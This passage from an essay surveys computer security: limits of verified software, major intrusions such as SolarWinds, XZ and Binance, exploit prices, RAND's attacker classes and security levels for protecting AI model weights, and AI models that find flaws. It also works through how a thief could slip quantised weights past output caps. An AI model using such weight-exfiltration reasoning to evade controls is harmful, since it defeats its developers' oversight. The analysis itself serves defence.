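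Qmail's security record is still remarkable for a program that thousands of organisations exposed to the internet. But it did relatively little and hardly changed after 1998, so Bernstein avoided the flaws that new features regularly introduce.

A cloud company uses a virtual machine monitor to divide a physical computer, called the host, into several virtual ones, called guests. It rents the guests to customers who may be hostile to each other. If a guest can write to the host's memory, it may be able to reach other customers' data. In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found a flaw that let a guest write to the host's memory. The monitor, which they did not name, was written in a memory-safe language.

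Memory-safe languages usually let programmers bypass their safety rules. In Rust, code marked "unsafe" can use memory addresses directly. A monitor needs some unsafe code because the hardware it controls works with raw addresses. The flaw was in one of these unsafe operations. A hostile guest could easily use it to crash the host's process, but Mythos Preview did not manage to use it to take over the host.

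The monitor was probably Firecracker, which Amazon's cloud business developed in Rust. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a Firecracker flaw that allows the same kind of out-of-bounds write, and it came out on the same day as Carlini and colleagues' account. AWS thanked Anthropic for reporting the flaw, and Anthropic lists it among its findings. However, Carlini and colleagues wrote that the flaw had no patch yet, while AWS announced fixed versions that afternoon. They most likely wrote before the release. Anthropic has published a digital fingerprint of its original report, but only the matching document would settle whether the monitor was Firecracker.

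A Firecracker guest sets the size of a message queue it shares with the host, and that size should be fixed once the device is running. The flaw let the guest change it later, so the host might read or write beyond the end of the queue. The faulty component was off by default, taking over the host required further unusual conditions, and AWS said no Amazon service was affected.

Firecracker had an earlier flaw of this type. A December 2019 notice, quoted by Alexander (2022) on the security site Openwall, describes a mistake in checking the limits of another channel between guest and host. A hostile guest could read up to 64 kilobytes of the host process's memory and also write to it. Both flaws, much like those in the systems Fonseca's team examined, were at the boundary where a carefully written program has to accept input from an untrusted one.

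### What proofs assume about hardware

A proof about software describes what each instruction does and relies on the processor to do exactly that. In January 2018, several groups of researchers published Spectre, an attack that works even when the program and its proof are correct.

Suppose the document server holds a list of 64 letters and returns the letter at any position a user requests, after checking that the position is in the list. Modern processors save time by predicting the result of such a check and continuing before it finishes. If an attacker first makes many valid requests, the processor will predict that the next check will succeed. The attacker then requests position 5,000, which is outside the list and may hold part of a password. The processor reads the value there and, if the next instruction uses it to look something up in a table, also fetches that table entry. When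 the check fails, the processor discards the results.

The table entry is now in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, so reading it again is slightly faster. The attacker never receives the secret letter, but can time a read of every entry to find which one the processor fetched, and so work out the letter.

The usual specification doesn't cover how long each memory access takes, so a program can satisfy it and still leak the password. *seL4* had warned about this general kind of gap eight years earlier. Engineers can reduce the leaks by changing the compiler, the operating system or the processor, but this usually slows programs down. Proving that no leaks remain would require an accurate model of the processor's timing, and processor makers rarely publish enough detail to build one.

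Memory chips can invalidate a proof more directly. They store each bit as an electric charge, in cells packed so closely that reading one row repeatedly in a short time can disturb the rows beside it, an effect known as Rowhammer. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues tested 129 memory modules from three makers and caused errors in 110 of them. In some modules, 139,000 accesses to one row, which take a fraction of a second, were enough to change a bit in another. The next year researchers at Google used Rowhammer to take full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary program, by changing a bit in the table that records which memory each program may use.

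A proof that no kernel instruction ever gives a program access to that table does not stop this attack, because the attack does not rely on such an instruction. Memory makers have since added defences, but in September 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich and Google bypassed them on all 15 of the newer DDR5 modules they tested, all from one large manufacturer.

Both attacks usually require the attacker to run code on the target machine, so they are serious for cloud computers, phones and web browsers, which run strangers' code all the time. They matter less for an aircraft's flight computer that runs only its owner's programs, until an attacker gets control of something like the camera software.

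### What proofs assume about mathematics

Proofs about encryption software usually show that the code follows a published standard, but the standard itself may not be secure. For example, RSA, a common method for signing and encrypting messages, is secure only if nobody can recover two large prime numbers from their product, and mathematicians have never proved that this is hard.

In early November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA keys after only weeks of research. According to Digg, one bypasses older protections on digital signatures and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. If attackers can share most of the work across many keys, keys that weren't worth attacking individually may become worth attacking together.

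This did not break encryption in general. Longer keys are much harder to factor, and the US standards agency NIST had told federal agencies to stop creating signatures with 1024-bit keys after 2013. But old devices stay in use for decades in places like hospitals and power companies, and some can't accept longer keys. A perfectly verified program that checks 1024-bit signatures would still accept a forged one, because the forgery would satisfy the formula in its specification.

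### What a proof removes and what it moves

*seL4* says that the kernel's proof takes "7500 lines of C code out of the equation". An attacker has to look for flaws in the code that the proof left out, the hardware, the specification or the programs running on the kernel.

In Anderson's calculation, Brian, the defender, loses because Paddy, the attacker, can use any of a million bugs. A proof can make Brian's job much easier by reducing the places worth searching to a short list that both of them can read, so that he can concentrate his larger team there. Csmith found no errors in CompCert's verified stages, and the red team failed to escape from Linux. Both results suggest that proofs do reduce the places worth searching.

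However, the remaining flaws may affect more people. A missing length check in the document server endangers only that server's users, while a leak in a popular processor or an overflow in Lean's runtime affects every system built on it. Many more people also have a reason to look for flaws in shared components, and one repair can help them all, but owners cannot easily patch a memory chip. A top-tier attacker has good reason to spend years on a shared component, because one success could work against many well-built targets.

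Specifications have the opposite problem, since each project has its own and may be the only one checking it. HACMS had expert engineers and plenty of funding, but one of its aircraft still left its permitted area. The engineers also had to decide what counted as an authorised command. Their quadcopter accepts commands from anyone with the right credentials, so an attacker who stole the operator's key could fly it away and all the theorems would still hold.

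## What intrusions and exploit prices show about the best-defended organisations

An attacker with a stolen key can get into a large company's systems, just as they can take over a quadcopter. In May 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began using a stolen key to read email that Microsoft stored for its customers. Investigators link the group to the Chinese government. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

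### A stolen key at Microsoft

When someone logs in to an email service, the service gives their browser a token, a short piece of data that proves who they are. Microsoft signed these tokens with a secret key. Anyone with a copy of the key could make a token for any user, and Microsoft's servers would accept it. Storm-0558 had a key from 2016.

That key should have been useless by 2023. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but delayed, and later that year stopped replacing such keys altogether because the manual process had contributed to a major outage. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how the email service checked tokens let it open government and business accounts too. Storm-0558 got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

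On 15 June the State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion, because the department had paid extra for a detailed log of mailbox access and had written its own alarm for unusual entries. Few if any other victims had bought that log. Microsoft then investigated 46 theories of how the group had obtained the key, and nine months later had not confirmed any of them.

The Board called the intrusion preventable because other cloud companies already had controls that could have blocked or exposed it. Google, for example, records as many of its tokens as it can in a database, so a forged token has no matching entry. The Board relied largely on what those companies said about themselves, but Microsoft supplied most of the facts about its own failures.

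When Microsoft cancelled the key, Storm-0558 almost immediately tried phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. The group wanted particular people's email, unlike the firewall attacker of early 2026.

### Google before and after 2009

Google built its controls after an intrusion into its own systems, and its analysts have since linked Storm-0558 to the group responsible. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) reports that the company detected the attack in mid-December 2009 and lost intellectual property. The intruders saw account details and email subject lines from two Gmail accounts, apparently while looking for Chinese human rights activists. The attack also targeted at least 20 other large companies.

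According to the *New York Times*, the attack began with a link in an instant message to a Google employee in China, and the intruders reached the source code of Google's login system. They exploited a flaw in Internet Explorer that Microsoft had not yet patched. Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, describes the company's defences at the time as "crunchy on the outside, chewy in the middle", meaning that anyone who got past the perimeter could reach a great deal.

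Google spent most of the next decade on a redesign called BeyondCorp. Under it, being on the office network gives an employee no special access, and each request must come from a user and device with permission for that service. Staff also log in with hardware keys that do not work on a fake login page.

No comparable theft from Google's core systems has become public since. In 2025, however, criminals copied contact details of Google's small-business customers from a database at Salesforce, a supplier. The theft was part of a campaign in which callers persuaded companies' employees to grant access.

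Outsiders don't know whether the group tried to break into Google again, or how hard it tried, so we can't treat Google and Microsoft as an experiment in which the same attacker tested two designs.

### Attacks through suppliers

The company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for monitoring networks. According to the US government, Russian intelligence officers broke into the system that SolarWinds used to build Orion and added a back door to updates released between March and June 2020. As with Thompson's compiler, the stored source code looked clean. The security company CrowdStrike found that malicious software had replaced one file during each build and then restored the original.

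Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, and those who updated promptly were more exposed than those who did not. The attackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, roughly 0.6% of the organisations they could have entered. They probably chose the most valuable targets and left the rest alone to avoid attention.

The security company FireEye uncovered the operation in December 2020, after someone stole its own attack tools. One early clue was a second phone registered to an employee's account for confirming logins.

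An attacker can also become the supplier. XZ is a free compression library that most Linux systems include, and for years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes, and other accounts, probably fake, pressed Collin to accept more help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in early 2024 released two versions with a back door that would have let the holder of a particular secret key run commands on many Linux servers.

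Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door that March, when he looked into why remote logins to a test machine were taking half a second longer than usual. It had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but few of the stable versions that companies run. If the code had been a little faster, it might have spread to millions of servers. Nobody has established who Jia Tan was, though the two years of patient work suggest that a state was responsible.

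### Insiders and job interviews

Organisations that are skilled at attacking other people's systems can still fail to protect their own. In spring 2016 a CIA employee copied at least 180 gigabytes of data, and possibly as much as 34 terabytes, from the network where the agency developed its hacking tools. The agency found out a year later, when WikiLeaks began publishing the material as "Vault 7". In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft.

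The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) calls day-to-day security on that network "woefully lax". Staff shared administrator passwords, there were no effective controls on removable drives, and no system monitored what users did. Yet the network had passed its official security certification. The folder holding the finished versions of the tools was better protected, and the task force thought WikiLeaks probably didn't have it. Fairly ordinary precautions may therefore have limited the damage, even from an insider.

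Attackers can also trick an honest employee. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) describes how thieves robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In September 2026 a Binance software engineer answered a fake job offer. At the second interview, the supposed employer told the engineer to download an assignment, which contained malicious code. Binance's security software did not detect it. By 20 October the attackers were moving on to two more devices, and on 29 October they used stolen credentials to make Binance's own systems approve the transfers.

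Binance also says the attackers compromised one of its internal AI tools. A tool that reads code and runs commands for engineers needs some of their permissions, so taking it over can be as useful as taking over an employee's account.

The FBI blames a North Korean state group for the theft, which North Korea denies. Most of the details come from Binance, which has hired an outside company to check them. Binance says it had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026. If the successful campaign was the 58th, it stopped 98%. Even a company that stops 99% of attempts has a 44% chance of letting at least one through in 58, if the attempts are independent. What happens after an attacker gets in therefore matters a great deal. Binance lost valuable time because it had to invent procedures for revoking access during the theft.

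### An attack that needed no mistake

In June 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky announced that someone had infected several of its employees' iPhones. An invisible message had taken control of the phones without anyone tapping anything. The attack, which Kaspersky named Operation Triangulation, combined four zero-days and used a hardware feature that Apple had never documented. The oldest traces dated from 2019.

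Kaspersky noticed unusual traffic on its office Wi-Fi network, not anything on the phones. It did not name a culprit. Russia's security service blamed the US National Security Agency and accused Apple of helping, which Apple denied.

| Intrusion | Way in | Did it need a flaw in the victim's software? | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 | A message to an employee | Yes | Google |
| CIA, 2016 | An employee | No | WikiLeaks, by publishing the files |
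| SolarWinds, 2020 | A supplier's update | No | FireEye, a customer |
| Microsoft, 2023 | A stolen key | Yes | The State Department, a customer |
| Triangulation, 2019–23 | A message nobody had to open | Yes, four | Kaspersky |
| XZ, 2024 | A supplier's maintainer | No | An outside engineer |
| Binance, 2026 | A fake job interview | None reported | Binance, once money was leaving |

In six of the seven cases, the attackers got in through a person, a key or a supplier. These are famous cases, not a random sample, so the true proportion could be quite different. Flawless software would probably have stopped Triangulation and made the attacks on Google and Microsoft much harder, but it would have done little to stop the other four.

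### What phone exploits cost

Triangulation used exploits that normally sell for millions of dollars. Brokers buy such exploits from researchers and resell them, mostly to governments, and some publish what they will pay. Software makers run bounty programmes that pay researchers to report flaws so the makers can fix them. The table shows top offers for attacks that take over a phone remotely. The brokers' figures come from their own lists and from reports by the news site TechCrunch.

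| Buyer | Year of offer | Target | Top offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zerodium, a US broker | 2019 | iPhone | $2 million |
| Operation Zero, a Russian broker | 2023 | iPhone or Android | $20 million |
| Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates | 2024 | iPhone | $7 million |
| Advanced Security Solutions, also in the Emirates | 2025 | Any smartphone | $20 million |
| Apple's bounty programme | Before November 2025 | iPhone | $1 million |
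| Apple's bounty programme | From November 2025 | iPhone | $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses |

At the same time, Apple raised its maximum reward for an attack that needs one tap from the victim from $250,000 to $1 million, and its maximum for breaking into a locked phone in the attacker's hands from $250,000 to $500,000. Between 2020 and late 2025, Apple paid $35 million to more than 800 researchers, an average of about $44,000 each.

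The increases suggest that iPhones have become harder to attack, but Apple may also have raised its rewards to compete with brokers, and a broker can advertise $20 million for publicity without paying it. Actual sales are rarely public, so it is hard to tell how the AI searches of 2026 have affected prices.

AI tools that find flaws could push exploit prices up or down. Suppose an agency values access to a target's phone at $300,000 a month. An exploit that will probably last 20 months is worth $6 million to the agency. If AI helps Apple find and fix flaws sooner, so that the exploit lasts only five months, it is worth $1.5 million, even though it was just as hard to build. A falling price could therefore mean that phones have become easier to attack or that defenders have become faster. If well-hidden flaws become scarce, the price could rise instead.

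A price also depends on what the seller gives up. A researcher who takes Apple's money has to hand over a working exploit for the latest hardware and software, and Apple then fixes the flaw. A broker may be able to sell the same exploit to several governments. Some owners never sell their exploits. The Russian news article *Уязвимость в iPhone нашли не для того, чтобы закрыть* (Antipov, 2026) describes a court dispute over an iPhone flaw that its finders kept from Apple so they could lease it out.

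### Why a high price does not make an organisation safe

Even $20 million is less than a quarter of the price of an F-35 fighter jet. A top-tier intelligence service can afford that for one important target, and using the exploit on 100 phones brings the cost to $200,000 each. The prices are good evidence that a modern iPhone keeps out nearly everyone else, at least at first, though later users may pay far less for a copy of the exploit. By November 2026 criminals were using government-grade spyware against ordinary iPhone owners, according to AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026).

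An attacker can also choose the cheapest route that works. If breaking into the directors' phones costs $7 million but a fake job interview costs $50,000 and works just as well, then attacking the company costs only $50,000.

Exploit makers are themselves vulnerable to theft by insiders. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former general manager at the US defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight secret exploit components and selling them to a Russian broker. US prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million, but Williams received only about $1.3 million. The broker got the components cheaply because Williams already had access to them.

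### Apple's two main defences

In 2022 Apple introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who think a government may be targeting them. It shrinks the attack surface by blocking most kinds of message attachment, some complicated web technologies and calls from strangers. In 2023 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that Lockdown Mode had warned some users of an attack with spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. Most people leave Lockdown Mode off because they want the features it blocks.

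Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement, which is always on, with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. The phone gives each block of memory one of 16 secret tags, and a program must present the matching tag to use that block. Suppose the document server's 64-byte space for a name has tag 5 and the next block has tag 9. When the program tries to write the 65th byte of a 72-byte name, it still presents tag 5, so the processor stops it. An attacker guessing a tag succeeds about once in 16 tries, or about once in 4,096 if the attack needs three correct guesses in a row. Each wrong guess crashes the program and may alert someone.

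The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple’s new memory protection?* (2025) notes that GrapheneOS, a security-focused system for Google's Pixel phones, already had a similar protection, though Apple claims to have fixed its shortcomings. Like memory-safe languages, memory tags don't protect against flaws other than memory errors.

Apple calls the change the most significant upgrade to memory safety in the history of consumer operating systems, and says both defences make spyware "drastically more expensive and difficult to develop". Its attack team tested the design for years before release. But Apple made these claims before the AI searches of 2026, and it clearly benefits if people believe them.

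Attackers have kept finding ways into Apple's products. In February 2026 Apple patched a zero-day that may have been used against specific people. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-20700* (2026), the reported attack was on versions before iOS 26. The iPhone 17, which has Memory Integrity Enforcement, has never run those versions, so this attack did not defeat that protection. In September Apple patched another zero-day, which Meta had reported (Kovacs, *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'*, 2026). We can't judge the new protection from that case without knowing whether any of the victims' phones had it.

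### What the strongest builders have in common

Apple could build Memory Integrity Enforcement because it designs both the phone's processor and its operating system. It can also send updates straight to its customers, and it employs people to attack its own products. Google has many of the same advantages. It runs its own data centres and services, and after 2009 it set up Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in Google's and other companies' software.

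Both companies have also kept spending for many years. Google pledged $10 billion over five years for cybersecurity. In July 2026, *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) announced a successor to BeyondCorp, under which Google checks each action by an employee or an AI agent instead of granting access to a whole application. Few organisations could keep a project like BeyondCorp going for over a decade.

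Their products still have flaws. Zero Day Initiative counted 273 flaws with CVE entries fixed in Apple's September 2026 releases (*The Apple Security Update Review for September 2026*, 2026). Updates cannot fix a flaw that researchers published in June, because it is in the start-up code built permanently into two generations of older Apple chips (Mendes, *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips*, 2026). Owners of the affected devices can protect themselves fully only by buying a newer one.

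Size and money may be necessary for resisting the best attackers, but Microsoft's case shows that they are not enough. Microsoft too had plenty of money, skilled attack teams and control over its own cloud, but it still lost the key. The Board blamed the company's priorities, and pointed to a consumer login system that Microsoft had designed more than 20 years earlier and never properly rebuilt. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, a comment on the findings, Board member Joyce (2024) credits Microsoft with significant efforts to fix such problems.

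### The cases nobody hears about

Outsiders cannot tell from the public record of intrusions alone whether the best defences almost always fail against top-tier attackers or work fairly well. Suppose 20 organisations have the best defences available. If top-tier attackers get into all 20 and one intrusion in ten becomes public, outsiders hear about two. They also hear about two if attackers get into only four and half of those intrusions become public.

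The known cases suggest that many intrusions stay hidden. The CIA's task force admitted that if a state had stolen the files and not published them, "we might still be unaware of the loss". That admission became public only after prosecutors used part of the task force's report in court, according to *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from Sen. Ron Wyden's office. Freund found the XZ back door largely by luck, and Triangulation had probably been running for about four years before Kaspersky detected it.

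Successful defences usually stay hidden too. A company may not know that it has stopped an intelligence service, and if it does, it has reason to keep quiet about how. Cloudflare, an internet company, was more open about an attack it stopped. In August 2022 it reported that three employees had typed their passwords into a fake login page, but the attackers couldn't get in because its staff used hardware keys like Google's. Attackers using much the same method broke into another company, Twilio. The attackers were probably criminals, so the case is weak evidence of how well a company can resist states.

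Attackers' own records would be better evidence, since they should include failed attacks. In December 2014 *Der Spiegel* published documents from Snowden's collection in which the National Security Agency ranked communications by how hard it found them to read. As of 2012 it had "major" problems with Tor, a network that hides who is talking to whom, and with TrueCrypt, a program for encrypting disks. However, an agency that cannot break the encryption may still be able to break into the computer at either end.

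## How experts grade defences against the most capable attackers

Outsiders seldom see an intelligence service's records, but they can ask people who have worked with or against the service about its capabilities. RAND did this for one asset, the weights of an AI model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a leading model's take up a terabyte or more. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring.

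For *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) interviewed 32 experts. Eighteen worked or had worked for leading AI companies, six worked on security for governments, six were prominent in the security industry and two specialised in insider threats. From these interviews and published cases, the researchers listed 38 ways to attack model weights, sorted attackers into five classes and estimated what each class could do.

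### Five classes of attacker

| Class | People and time | Budget for one operation | Should be stopped by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
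| OC4: ordinary operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the best services | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

OC stands for operational capacity. Insiders belong in OC3 despite having far less money, because they already have access. The two highest classes can also use a state's other resources, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications.

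According to Nevo and colleagues, the most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 ones. At full budget, one OC5 operation costs as much as 100 OC4 operations. These numbers seem at least plausible given public figures. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and the US Defense Department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for such operations in 2020.

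The experts then scored each attack's chance of success from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (above 80%). These are some of the scores.

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick an employee | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Find and exploit one zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Draw on a large supply of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribe someone | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Get an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
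| Reach a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Break in with armed force | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

OC5 attackers get the top score on 20 of the 38 attacks, OC4 attackers on nine and OC3 attackers on two. But the scores assume that the target is an average technology company with only SL1 defences, and an attack counts as successful even if it only brings the attacker closer to the weights. They therefore show what a strong defence has to withstand, but give little indication of how often one would fail.

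### The same file at SL3, SL4 and SL5

For each level, RAND's 2024 report lists measures that should roughly achieve it. Each level also includes everything in the levels below.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | A few centrally managed copies on dedicated machines | Physically separate machines with few, tightly controlled connections | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that cannot output the weights |
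| What can leave | Software makes copying hard, for example by capping output | Hardware caps all output, for example at 5% of the file's size a year | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network |
| Physical access | Two locked doors or guard posts; hourly sweeps for intruders | No phones or laptops nearby | Armed guards; nobody works on the system alone |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

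Suppose the weights fill two terabytes, with 16 bits for each number, and a cap on output lets out 5% of that a year, or 100 gigabytes. Stealing the whole file would take 20 years. However, a thief inside the system could round each number to four bits, which often leaves a usable model. The file would then be 500 gigabytes and take five years to steal. If a quarter of the model were enough to be dangerous, the theft would take only 15 months. Nevo and colleagues recommend a large safety margin for this reason.

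The 50 gigabytes a month that SL5 allows out must leave on small disks or similar devices, each with room for at most a hundredth of the weights, and several people must approve every transfer. A thief would need to get about 25 disguised disks past the reviewers to remove even the 500-gigabyte version of this file, although the limit adds up to 600 gigabytes a year and so looks looser than SL4's.

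The layers of defence are meant to be independent, so that each one holds even if all the others fail. If an attacker has an 80% chance of beating each layer, it will get through two layers 64% of the time, four layers 41% of the time and eight layers 17% of the time. If there is also a 10% chance of a weakness that defeats every layer at once, such as a flaw in a processor they all use, the attacker's chance against eight layers rises to 25%, and adding more layers cannot bring it below 10%.

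None of these measures would fully protect a company's training methods, which an engineer can carry out of the building in her head.

### Whether anyone can reach SL5

The 2024 report says that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". Its summary says more specifically that no one can yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers. An isolated network can protect weights during training, but a company also wants to sell access to its model. To protect the weights then, the researchers proposed a sealed device that would store them and answer users' requests but have no way to output the weights, though they knew of no such device.

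RAND thought that developing and installing the missing defences might take "e.g., five years", but it gives no calculation, so the figure seems to be only an illustration. It also expected companies to need help from the national security community, which could recommend trustworthy suppliers of hardware and software, advise on tamper-proof enclosures and help protect staff from foreign agents. Even then, RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for the four lower levels. It says those levels "can likely thwart" the attackers they are meant to stop, while SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations.

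RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that organisations could build SL5 data centres now, using proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them with devices that let data travel in only one direction, and uses formal methods for the most critical components. Like the terminal built on seL4, it keeps the trusted part small by giving up features.

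This is a real but limited change from 2024. The new data centres would only run finished models, and would have limited connections, fixed software and few people allowed inside. Training and research would be hard under those conditions. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and proposes detailed design and prototyping as the next step. The 2026 report is evidence that engineers think they know how to build one kind of SL5 system, but it does not show that such a system would survive an attack.

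A broader effort, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The first version has 43 controls, mostly for buildings, hardware and staff, because these take years to arrange. *Security Architecture*, a part of the standard, says that today's AI chips still fall short and that their makers' threat models leave out physical attacks. Another part, *Open Questions*, asks whether suitable chips will be available in time and whether companies could still train a model across several distant sites.

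Software is another obstacle. According to the Institute for Progress, a leading AI company may have up to billions of lines of code. At seL4's $400 a line, proving one billion of those lines correct would cost $400 billion, so any SL5 design has to keep most of that code away from the weights.

People disagree about how much of this a company can do alone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that SL5 requires measures far beyond what private firms can provide, including isolated facilities at secure locations and help in detecting foreign agents. The need for help in detecting agents is the more convincing example, because a rich company can build an isolated data centre but has no access to the foreign intelligence reports that might show whether an employee is a spy.

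### What AI companies have reached

Companies say little in public about which level they have reached. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had adopted a security standard meant to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically, so it is closest to SL3. Google's safety framework of February 2025 recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. A company may not have reached the level it recommends.

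In a talk that month called *Security*, a leader of the SL5 Task Force, a group that plans how AI companies could reach SL5, estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4. The estimate is personal, comes from someone who campaigns for stronger security, and is now more than a year old. But it is consistent with the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which says that current best practice does not reach SL5. The Task Force wants US companies to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to.

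Outside audits could eventually provide better evidence. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. There is no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

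A company can meet the December deadline without completing an audit. An auditor of model safety might also focus on what a model does for its users and pay little attention to whether a foreign intelligence service could steal it. Each company will hire its own auditor, an arrangement that encouraged product makers to look for lenient laboratories under the Common Criteria.

Auditors would also need a standard to audit against. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that companies were either treating AI data centres like ordinary ones or improvising their own controls. NIST has since published a first draft of guidance for AI data centres, described in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

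### An older grading

The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), written for the US Defense Department, sorted attackers into six tiers. Defense One's *DOD highly vulnerable to cyberattack from sophisticated opponents* (2013) reports that attackers in the top two tiers can spend billions of dollars and many years creating vulnerabilities in systems that seem well protected, much as later happened to SolarWinds customers. The Board thought only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, could do this, and that the US military could not confidently defend its systems against them.

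The Board and RAND agree that very few attackers belong in the top tier, and that the defenders they studied could not reliably stop them. Neither counted how many organisations in the world could. The Board studied the US military and RAND studied AI companies, so a small, secret network somewhere might be better defended than either. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be, because both drew on the same national security community.

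### How far to trust the grades

Nobody can check RAND's scores against outcomes, because there is no record of how many OC4 operations organisations at SL3 or SL4 have faced and how many succeeded. Weather forecasters have records of outcomes, so they can check whether it rains on 70% of the days to which they give a 70% chance.

An outside team could test some of the levels. An exercise with 100 people and $10 million would roughly imitate an OC4 operation, though the team could not legally threaten or bribe anyone without special arrangements. If ten such attempts on SL4 systems all failed, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%, and the tests would have cost $100 million. Ten tests at OC5 could cost $10 billion, so the top grade will probably remain a matter of judgement.

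The experts' judgements may not be independent either. More than half of them had worked for leading AI companies, and they saw draft scores before suggesting corrections, which may have made their answers more alike. Most also scored only a minority of the attacks. Lahav runs the AI security company Irregular, which has an interest in how seriously people take these threats.

Yet the experts disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If half the experts put an attack's chance of success at 10% and the other half at 90%, the average is 50%, which none of them believes. Nevo and colleagues describe these disagreements and say that not all the experts support the conclusions, but a reader who sees only a single score in each cell of the table could easily miss this.

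The researchers included a few attacks for which there was no public evidence because several experts said they had happened. They argue that an assessment based only on public cases would underestimate attackers, since many of the national security experts said that most of the top state attacks they know of never became public. That is a good reason to consult such experts, but successful defences are often secret too. The report gives several reasons why its scores might be too low, but no comparable list of reasons why they might be too high.

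The scores also predate the AI models of 2026. In 2024 the experts gave an attacker with $1,000 at most a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a zero-day, and one with $10,000 between 20% and 40%. Two years later, Mythos Preview found and exploited the FreeBSD flaw after a single request, and several hundred searches of FFmpeg for flaws cost $10,000. The researchers had marked seven attacks that could change very rapidly, including tricking employees and cracking passwords, but finding zero-days was not among them.

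RAND defines each level by the attackers it should stop, but in practice a company reaches a level by working through a list of measures. If AI lets ten criminals do what once took 100 people in a state service, a company could follow the whole SL3 list and no longer have SL3 security. Nevo and colleagues said the lists were not a standard and expected them to need correction. By July 2026, however, the agenda of a NIST workshop (2026) included a talk on a RAND standard for SL3 and another on the new SL5 standard.

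## Experiments in writing and proving secure software with AI

AI models have made flaws cheaper to find since RAND's experts graded attackers, and they could also make secure software cheaper to build. So far, the results depend heavily on what people ask for. A developer who asks only for a working program usually gets one, but it often has a serious flaw. Researchers have recently had much better results when they asked for a machine-checked proof.

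### Flaws in code that AI writes

In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes a programmer's code, on tasks where a security mistake was likely. About 40% of its completions were vulnerable. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) notes that two later studies of people using assistants partly conflict. In one, 47 participants wrote less secure code with an assistant on most tasks, yet felt more confident about it. In the other, students writing a small program in C made at most about 10% more critical mistakes with an assistant than without.

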